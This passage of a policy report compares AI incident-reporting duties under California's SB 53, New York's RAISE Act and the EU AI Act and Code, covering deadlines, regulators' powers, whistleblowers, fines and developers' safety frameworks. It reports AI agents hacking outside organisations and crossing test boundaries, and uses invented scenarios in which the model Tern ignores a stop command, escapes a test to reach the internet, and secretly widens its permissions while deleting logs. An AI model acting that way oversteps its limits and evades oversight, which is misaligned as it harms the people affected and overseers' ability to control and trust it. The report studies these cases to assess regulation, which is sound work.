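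According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code also sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including the removal of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself. The Act's four kinds of harm do not include such breaches. The Code may treat them as serious incidents in themselves, or the deadline may apply only when a breach also causes one of the listed harms. The Code supports the narrower reading, because it gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. A company could also treat the theft of its weights as serious harm to property, since they may be its most valuable asset.

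*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes legal experts who question how far regulators' powers extend to models that cross the boundaries of a test. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable, but that future cases may not be.

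### The deadlines

| Rule | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| California and New York | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
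| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Any serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days | Same |

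*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that Article 55 sets no fixed reporting deadline and that the Code puts the duty into practice for signatories. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must therefore work out for itself what counts as undue delay. Signatories can miss the Code's deadlines in "exceptional circumstances".

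The 24-hour rule in the two states applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. Suppose terrorists steal a model's weights and announce that they will use the model to attack a city the next day. The danger is imminent, but the theft does not meet the weights clause because it has not yet injured anyone, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. The company would presumably call the police anyway, but these laws would not require it to. When the rule does apply, the developer must tell an authority suited to the incident, such as a police force, which need not be the agency that receives ordinary reports.

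Federal rules could eventually replace the state deadlines. California and New York both let their agencies designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards, which a developer can then choose to follow instead. New York would still get a copy of each federal report, but California's law does not require one. The White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force then put an official in charge of designing a process for such reports.

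### When the clock starts

Suppose an agent built on Tern, a model from the invented company Halden, controls medicine pumps in a hospital in Lyon. On 1 March 2027, the hospital tells Halden that the agent ignored a command to stop and that a patient has died. On 4 March, a Halden engineer reads the logs and sees that Tern kept changing the dose after the command. On 22 March, Halden's investigators conclude that Tern caused the death.

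New York's deadline would be 7 March, because the logs gave Halden enough facts for a reasonable belief. A regulator might argue that the hospital's message was enough, which would make the report due on 4 March. Under the EU Code, Halden would have until 14 March, ten days after it learned that Tern was involved. The Code applies even without proof that the model caused the death, as long as the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a similar trigger for high-risk systems under Article 73.

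California's deadline depends on what "discovering" means. Halden's report is due on 19 March if it discovered the incident when the engineer read the logs, or on 6 April if it did so only when the investigators reached their conclusion. City & State describes the Californian rule as requiring that an incident has definitely taken place, which supports the later date. However, the statute does not define "discovering", and a court could choose the earlier date.

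The 18-day difference matters because Halden controls the investigation. If the law is read to start the clock on the later date, a company can postpone its deadline by investigating slowly, and may never have to report if it never reaches a conclusion. New York's wording makes such delay harder, because officials who later obtain the engineer's messages can argue that the company already knew enough, whatever its lawyers had concluded. But the company must still have learned the facts, as none of these rules expressly starts the clock when a careful company would have noticed the problem.

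The Code partly makes up for this by committing signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report them. California requires large developers only to follow the method for identifying incidents that they chose for their own frameworks.

Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their internal procedures let staff distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. Whoever makes that call may effectively decide whether the state learns of the event.

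### What a report must contain

California and New York require the same four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

A report could meet these requirements in one paragraph. It does not have to include the incident's cause, the number of people harmed, the safeguards that failed or anything the company has done in response. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but is not required to.

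The EU Code requires much more. A signatory's initial report contains, to the best of its knowledge:

- the start and end dates;
- the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the available material on the model's role;
- the company's response;
- any action it recommends to the authorities.

If some of this information is missing, the company records that. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It also adds any patterns from the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident.

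Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures, so it also has some influence over when the final report is due. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares this principle to Europe's rules on data breaches and says it remains to be seen whether it will hold in practice.

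### Three invented events

In the first event, an intruder copies Tern's weights from Halden's servers and nobody is hurt. In the second, an agent built on Tern is taking a test of hacking skill when it finds a gap in the test environment and uses it to reach the internet. It reads a few public web pages and stops. In the third, Halden's engineers are using Tern for everyday programming when it gives itself extra permissions and deletes the log entries that would have revealed the change.

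| Event | California | New York | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Uncertain; within 5 days if the theft counts as a serious incident |
| Agent leaves its test and damages nothing | Not reportable, unless it also deceived Halden and the other conditions of the deception clause apply | Same | Probably not reportable |
| Model hides its actions from staff in ordinary use | Reportable within 15 days if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable within 72 hours on the same condition | Not reportable unless a listed harm follows |

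The theft shows the problem with requiring an injury before an incident must be reported. If the thief used Tern a year later to make a poison and someone fell ill, the theft would become reportable in California and New York only once Halden learned of the connection, which it might never do. *Designing escalation criteria* identifies this as a general problem, because the developer sees the theft but the harm happens outside its systems. The paper argues for raising the alarm before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. A stolen frontier model could easily meet all three conditions.

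The agent escaped Halden's control, at least briefly, but it hurt nobody and did not deceive the company. Exploiting a gap in a network is not in itself a deceptive technique. Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In Europe, the answer could change if the agent had read private data instead of public pages, since that might breach duties that protect fundamental rights.

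The hidden permissions meet almost every condition of the deception clause. Tern deceived its developer and subverted the company's monitoring, and it did so outside any test. The clause also requires that the episode show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Halden could reasonably conclude that it does, because a model that secretly widens its own access may be harder to control. Halden could also conclude that it doesn't if the permissions were trivial and expired within an hour. Halden must explain why the event qualifies if it files a report, but it doesn't have to send anyone its reasons for deciding that the event does not qualify.

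In the EU, the same event would probably not be a serious incident, although the Code lists a model's ability to deceive and to evade oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk. Halden might still have to update its Model Report. The two states may therefore learn of a deceptive model but not of a theft, while the reverse may be true in the EU.

### Near misses that no law covers

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories report data on near misses only when it relates to a serious incident that did happen. The state laws do not use the term, and their deception clause covers only one kind of near miss. Unless they also infringe fundamental rights in the EU, the following events fall outside all the definitions:

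- An agent openly breaks out of its limits, and someone stops it before it does serious harm.
- A model gives a customer expert help with a biological weapon, and the police arrest the customer before an attack.
- An intruder tries to steal a model's weights, and the company's defences hold.
- A model deceives a customer or an outside evaluator about what it is doing, and no serious harm follows.
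- A model deceives its developer in a test built to provoke deception, even if its method is one that nobody had foreseen.

There are reasons to leave some of these out. Failed break-ins may be so common that reports of them would make the important ones hard to find, and a duty to report every alarming test result could discourage companies from running difficult tests. These reasons are weaker when an agent escapes or a customer gets real help with a weapon. Such events should be rarer, and only luck or quick action prevents them from becoming disasters. GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend the reporting duty to near misses.

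A developer may still mention a near miss in a transparency report, a Model Report or a confidential summary of internal risks, but only if its own assessments cover the event. Cal OES's yearly report on critical safety incidents will not cover near misses, so it could accurately record no incidents for a year in which a thief copied a frontier model and an agent escaped from a test.

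## Who can check a report, and what does a false or missing one cost?

Officials' powers over a report depend heavily on where the developer files it. California's agency must read incident reports but has no special power to investigate them. New York's office will be able to write rules that require developers to provide more information. Only the EU's AI Office can require a company to hand over a model for testing, though it doesn't do so automatically. In all three places, employees may be the most likely to expose a false report.

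### California's two agencies

Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to Cal OES, an agency that mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. According to the text published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, the statute requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers and allows it to review reports from the public. The statute does not define what a review involves, and its section on these reports does not let the agency demand logs, interview engineers or test a model. Cal OES can ask follow-up questions, but the section doesn't require a company to answer them. The section also doesn't require Cal OES to review the internal-use summaries.

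The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that Cal OES also lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour. It urges the state to give Cal OES and the Attorney General access to specialists who can evaluate incidents and catastrophic risks.

Only the Attorney General can seek a fine. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

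- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own frontier AI framework.

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. It does not apply to smaller frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue, for example, must report incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the section sets no penalty for breaking either rule.

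SB 53 gives the Attorney General no new way to check whether a report is true. California's general law allows investigative subpoenas, and in a lawsuit, such as the one California has brought against OpenAI, the state can obtain internal documents and question staff under oath. These are strong tools, but the Attorney General needs a reason to use them, which a one-paragraph incident report may not provide and a missing report won't. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a company creates a danger without breaking a law.

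Each agency must weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before passing an incident report to other officials. The law exempts the reports from public records requests.

The public may learn something from the anonymised report that Cal OES will send to the legislature and the governor each year from 2027. Few companies train models this large, so the agency may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous. Unless Cal OES finds a way to verify the incidents, its report will only summarise what the companies themselves reported.

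### New York's new office

From January 2027, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the same kinds of report. The department regulates banks and insurers, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, so it has more experience supervising companies than Cal OES. But the RAISE Act gives the office the same basic task of reviewing incident reports, and no express power to inspect a developer or test its model.

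The office's main advantage is its power to write rules. The New York State Senate's text suggests several subjects for new reporting requirements, including what happened after a critical safety incident. The office could require every company to follow its short initial report with an account of the cause and the repairs. It could perhaps also ask for the test results behind a risk summary. A rule that let officials test the model themselves would probably exceed the office's power, since the clause concerns the reporting and publication of information.

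An earlier version of the act would have given officials more to compare. According to MultiState, it would have let the state's Attorney General read a company's full safety protocol, while the public saw a redacted one. The final act requires companies to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't expressly entitle the Attorney General to see them.

The office must consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General. The act exempts incident reports from New York's freedom of information law. An exemption intended for the summaries cites the section on published documents instead of the one that requires the summaries. A journalist might challenge that apparent error in court, though other exemptions could still keep the contents of the summaries confidential.

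New York's yearly report starts in January 2028, a year later than California's, and can cover more. Besides anonymised incidents, it must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes it recommends to the act. The office could use it to describe companies' internal-use summaries in general terms. The public list of companies that have filed disclosure statements should also help outsiders identify large frontier developers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one, OpenAI, from public information.

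The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, for the same four failures as in California. The law firm Davis Polk notes a gap in how the act enforces its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The wording seems to allow a penalty when a large developer breaks the ban, so the gap concerns the smaller frontier developers. The office can also fine a company $1,000 for each day that its disclosure statement is missing or false, or $365,000 for a full year. People harmed by a false report cannot sue under the act.

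### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has supervised providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but for the first year it could only ask for their cooperation. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that become progressively more intrusive:

- **Information (Article 91).** The office can require a company to provide documents such as its technical documentation and Model Reports.
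- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The office can require a company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

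Article 92 is the only provision in the three regimes that gives a regulator a full independent check. If a developer states in its Model Report that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons, an expert appointed by the office could repeat the tests, try harder ones and compare the results with the report.

Testing is less useful for checking an incident report. It can show what a model can do, but not whether the model deleted a company's logs on a particular day. Officials would need the company's records to establish that, and would have to know what to ask for. None of the three articles lets the office question employees directly, although the office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company.

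The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act applies the same maximum to a company that ignores an information request or refuses access to a model, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for those failures. If a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without a fine.

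How often officials will use these powers is uncertain. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards informal compliance talks as its "first tool of choice" and may use formal powers when talks are not enough. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 also have a transition period, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so the office may not yet be able to enforce every duty for them.

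Staffing limits the office too. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

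### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

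The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Many of the questions were unrelated to catastrophic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked over 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety. She said the Commission didn't send these questions to the others because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

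The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how a company prevents people, or an AI, from stealing its model, including the physical protection of its infrastructure;
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators;
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how it monitors the use of a model after releasing it.

A company can answer all of these questions in writing, so the first use of the new powers produced more self-reports. These are still better than reports that companies design themselves. Officials chose the subjects, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward one. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. It can also compare companies' answers, and a company that gives evaluators three days with a model might look poor beside one that gives them a month. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, then fine the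 company if it still doesn't answer.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. In October, Euronews reported that requests had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen described in October closely match those she listed in August, so these may be the same requests. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents like these hacks, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If it doesn't, the office may find it hard to insist on answers about them.

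On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier threatened further action, telling reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. The public has not seen the companies' answers, and it knows roughly what officials asked because Virkkunen chose to describe the questions.

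### Employees as a check from inside

A regulator usually needs a reason to suspect a report before it investigates, and an employee who knows the facts can supply that reason. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

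A company may not retaliate against an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If a fired employee shows in court that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

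Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except for those that accuse them.

Earlier drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, the San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protection to employees in safety roles. The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group, had backed an early draft and said the narrower definition threatened transparency. By comparison, federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard.

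Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. He also took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets. That fear is a stronger reason to restrict what people may disclose to the public than to restrict who may speak to the Attorney General, because the law already exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

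The law lets a covered employee report a danger before anyone is hurt, and it requires reasonable cause, not proof. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the law's narrowness when it concluded that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred. It appears to have treated the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is covered, as a list of what those people may report. The danger must still be very large to qualify, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger to 49 people would fall short. The institute worries that people will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a risk is large enough to count as catastrophic.

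California's older whistleblower law also gives some protection to employees outside safety roles, such as product engineers. It covers any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, and a false transparency report or a missing incident report violates SB 53. This broader protection may do more to keep self-reports truthful than the protection for covered employees does.

Contractors and outside evaluation firms have neither protection, even though companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The new law also doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost it much more. Other critics think the law went too far. *More on SB 53* argues that California already had significant protections and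 that the additions have serious side effects.

Under SB 53, incident reports go to Cal OES, while covered employees' warnings about catastrophic risk go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Unless the agencies share what they receive, Cal OES could review a company's account without knowing that an employee disputes it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that, from 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised information about covered employees' disclosures.

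New York's act has no whistleblower section, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState. Employees there must rely on general state law, which protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, the San Francisco Public Press reports. That law is broader than California's rules in some ways. It covers contractors and can apply to a danger to a single person, according to the Institute for Law & AI. New York's employees mainly lack a guaranteed anonymous channel inside the company and the regular updates that come with it.

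The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes it as a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. The office opened separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on a provider's model. But many of the best-placed witnesses work in California, and SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco who wrote to the AI Office might be able to stay anonymous but could struggle to win protection in a Californian court.

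### Fines compared with revenue

The state penalties are fixed sums, while the EU maximum rises with a company's turnover. The table compares them for a company just above the $500 million threshold, for the invented company Halden, and for Google's parent, Alphabet. Christoph wrote in 2026 that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, which implies a yearly turnover of more than €300 billion.

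| Company | California, one violation ($1 million) | New York, later violation ($3 million) | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above $500 million in revenue | 0.2% of revenue | 0.6% | €15 million, or about 3% |
| Halden, $2 billion | 0.05% | 0.15% | $60 million, or 3% |
| Alphabet, more than €300 billion | About 0.0003% | About 0.001% | More than €9 billion, or 3% |

Alphabet takes in $1 million roughly every two minutes. For a company that size, the state fines would cost less than even a short delay in releasing a model.

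These maximums apply to each violation, so repeated false statements could cost more. But neither state's penalty section specifies how to count violations. If a company repeats one misleading sentence in its framework and in five transparency reports, a court might find one violation or six. Even for six violations, Halden would owe California at most $6 million, or 0.3% of its yearly revenue.

Beyond any fine, a court judgment that a company lied about a catastrophic risk could drive away customers and lead lawmakers to write stricter rules. Christoph found a milder version of this effect in the Commission's first year of enforcing its Digital Services Act against large online platforms. The Commission issued no fines in its first cases that year, but platforms took their duties more seriously once it opened proceedings. For the largest developers, the state laws may deter lying mainly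 through the risk of exposure.

### What happens to a false report

Suppose Halden states in its transparency report that its model Tern gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, but the company has left out a test in which Tern did.

In California, Halden publishes the report on its own website, and the law doesn't require any agency to review it. The Attorney General could prove the omission with Halden's internal test results but would have no obvious reason to ask for them unless an employee came forward. New York's office would be in much the same position. It could have written a rule requiring companies to submit such results, but Halden could still leave out the same test. Both states therefore rely entirely on companies to report honestly, and the penalty is modest if someone else exposes a lie.

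To hide the test in the EU, Halden would also have to leave it out of its Model Report, and the AI Office could have experts test Tern independently. They might well find the ability that Halden concealed. But the law doesn't require the office to test every model, and the office has only about 40 people working on safety, so it would probably have to choose a few.

Now suppose Halden has hidden an incident, such as the episode in which Tern secretly widened its own permissions. Testing Tern months later might show that it can do this, but not that it happened. The logs are on Halden's servers, and officials in all three places would need a reason to ask for them. Without a tip from an employee, they would probably never learn that a report was missing.

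## What have developers' risk documents shown so far?

The best-known American developers have all published or updated a safety framework since December 2025. California has no public list of the companies that SB 53 covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That count is only a rough guide, because the same article also says current models fall far below the law's compute threshold, which would mean the law covers almost no companies.

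*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides a better record. It collects every public version of the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The table combines that record with the European Commission's list of EU Code signatories.

| Developer | Framework published or revised since December 2025 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Signed |
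| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025, with later versions up to July 2026 | Signed |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | New version, 2026 | Signed |
| xAI | New version, June 2026 | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only |
| Meta | Version 2, 2026 | Refused |

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies plus xAI, which signed only one chapter and so must show in another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Most of the companies listed are not frontier developers, and the Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

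Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. He has a point about scope, since the Code calls for a risk report before release and the Act doesn't. Meta still expanded its public framework. Zhu counted 57 new commitments in the 2026 version, more than in any other revision in the study.

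### Two sets of rules

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frontier AI frameworks, so it matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a new framework for the law and kept their older policies.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework remains a voluntary policy, and OpenAI still calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI says the two differ partly because the older policy doesn't depend on the compute thresholds in the laws.

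OpenAI makes a firmer promise in its voluntary policy, which commits it to halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. In the safeguards section of its legal framework, OpenAI promises to withhold a model while the remaining risk exceeds the level OpenAI considers acceptable. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the legal framework but probably not for breaking the voluntary policy. The ban on false statements could still apply if OpenAI misdescribed how it had followed either.

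Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls its Frontier Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that campaigns on these issues. But Zhu found that Anthropic had moved at least one set of commitments, on security audits, from the voluntary policy into a compliance document. Anthropic didn't mention the move when it explained the revision.

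Neither company has said it wrote a separate document to limit its legal exposure. But SB 53's fines give companies a reason to promise little, and the result is consistent with that.

### What is specific and what is vague

The most detailed review of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), appeared just before SB 53 took effect. It scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

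The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The youth of AI risk management may partly explain this, but a company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the best practice was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

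Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had committed to in writing, so a company could score better or worse than its actual practices deserve.

Frameworks tend to be most specific about weapons and cyberattacks and least specific about how much risk is acceptable. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the level of risk they would tolerate, often because they used vague words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. On loss of control, companies usually described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Many also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", even about pausing development.

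OpenAI's legal framework, written five months after the duty began, follows much the same pattern. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. An evaluator could design an experiment to test for this. The top cyber tier is also fairly concrete. It covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

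OpenAI also sets out three tiers for loss of control but calls them "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it believes monitoring after release may address better than testing before release. OpenAI ultimately makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed any threshold, and it gives no figure for acceptable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the lack of explicit numerical thresholds as typical of these frameworks, in contrast to aviation and nuclear power.

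Documents from smaller publishers are even thinner. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 1,394 model cards that mention the EU's AI Act on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. In 1,128 of them, the mention was mostly a short statement about who was responsible for compliance and didn't explain how anyone had complied. Few of these publishers have the legal duties of a frontier developer, but the study suggests that companies may write very little when a law requires documentation and nobody reads it closely.

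### Did disclosure improve after the duty began?

SB 53 requires a company to justify any material change to its framework, which should make it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise. Zhu tracked 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers and checked, for each material change, whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about it. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its trigger or how strongly it bound the company.

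In eight of the revisions, the developer had published some account, and these eight contained 392 material changes:

| How the developer's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned only the general type of commitment, or left out the direction | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. An earlier version referred to research "substantially accelerating" and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an illustration. The next version compared the pace with "historical rates" instead. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

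Anthropic has done more than the other developers to document its changes, publishing a marked-up comparison of old and new text for five revisions of its voluntary policy. It published no comparison for the largest revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, which dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening such commitments, but its account left out 27 of the 86 material changes and only partly described another 31.

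When developers changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it elsewhere 75% of the time. If the 173 entirely new commitments are also counted, weakened and removed commitments make up slightly under half of all changes. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakened commitments, since the people who write accounts of the changes may be keener to describe what they have added.

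The new duty did not visibly improve results on this measure. Developers did not clearly identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after it. The increase could easily be due to chance, because there were so few revisions and the mix of companies differed between the two periods. Zhu also notes that transparency has declined on the Foundation Model Transparency Index after an early improvement.

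xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including the one in June 2026, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. Had xAI made those changes to its official framework under SB 53, it would probably have owed the public a justification. But the statute does not define a "material modification", and Zhu's definition applies to single commitments instead of whole documents, so the count doesn't prove a violation.

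Zhu's percentages are approximate. A Claude model did much of the initial coding, other runs and models checked it, and Zhu was the only human who decided disputed cases. On a sample of 50 changes and commitments, two other Claude models produced rates of unclear disclosure of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. Their labels differed from Zhu's mainly on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. In their coding, as in Zhu's, most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

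### Two accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had announced in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity and that it was activating the associated safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special protection for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and the hiding of abilities, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without that protection. OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding.

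OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the rule, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said it needed the extra protection only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model, the same document in which it reported on following the rule. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI did not find the original wording ambiguous.

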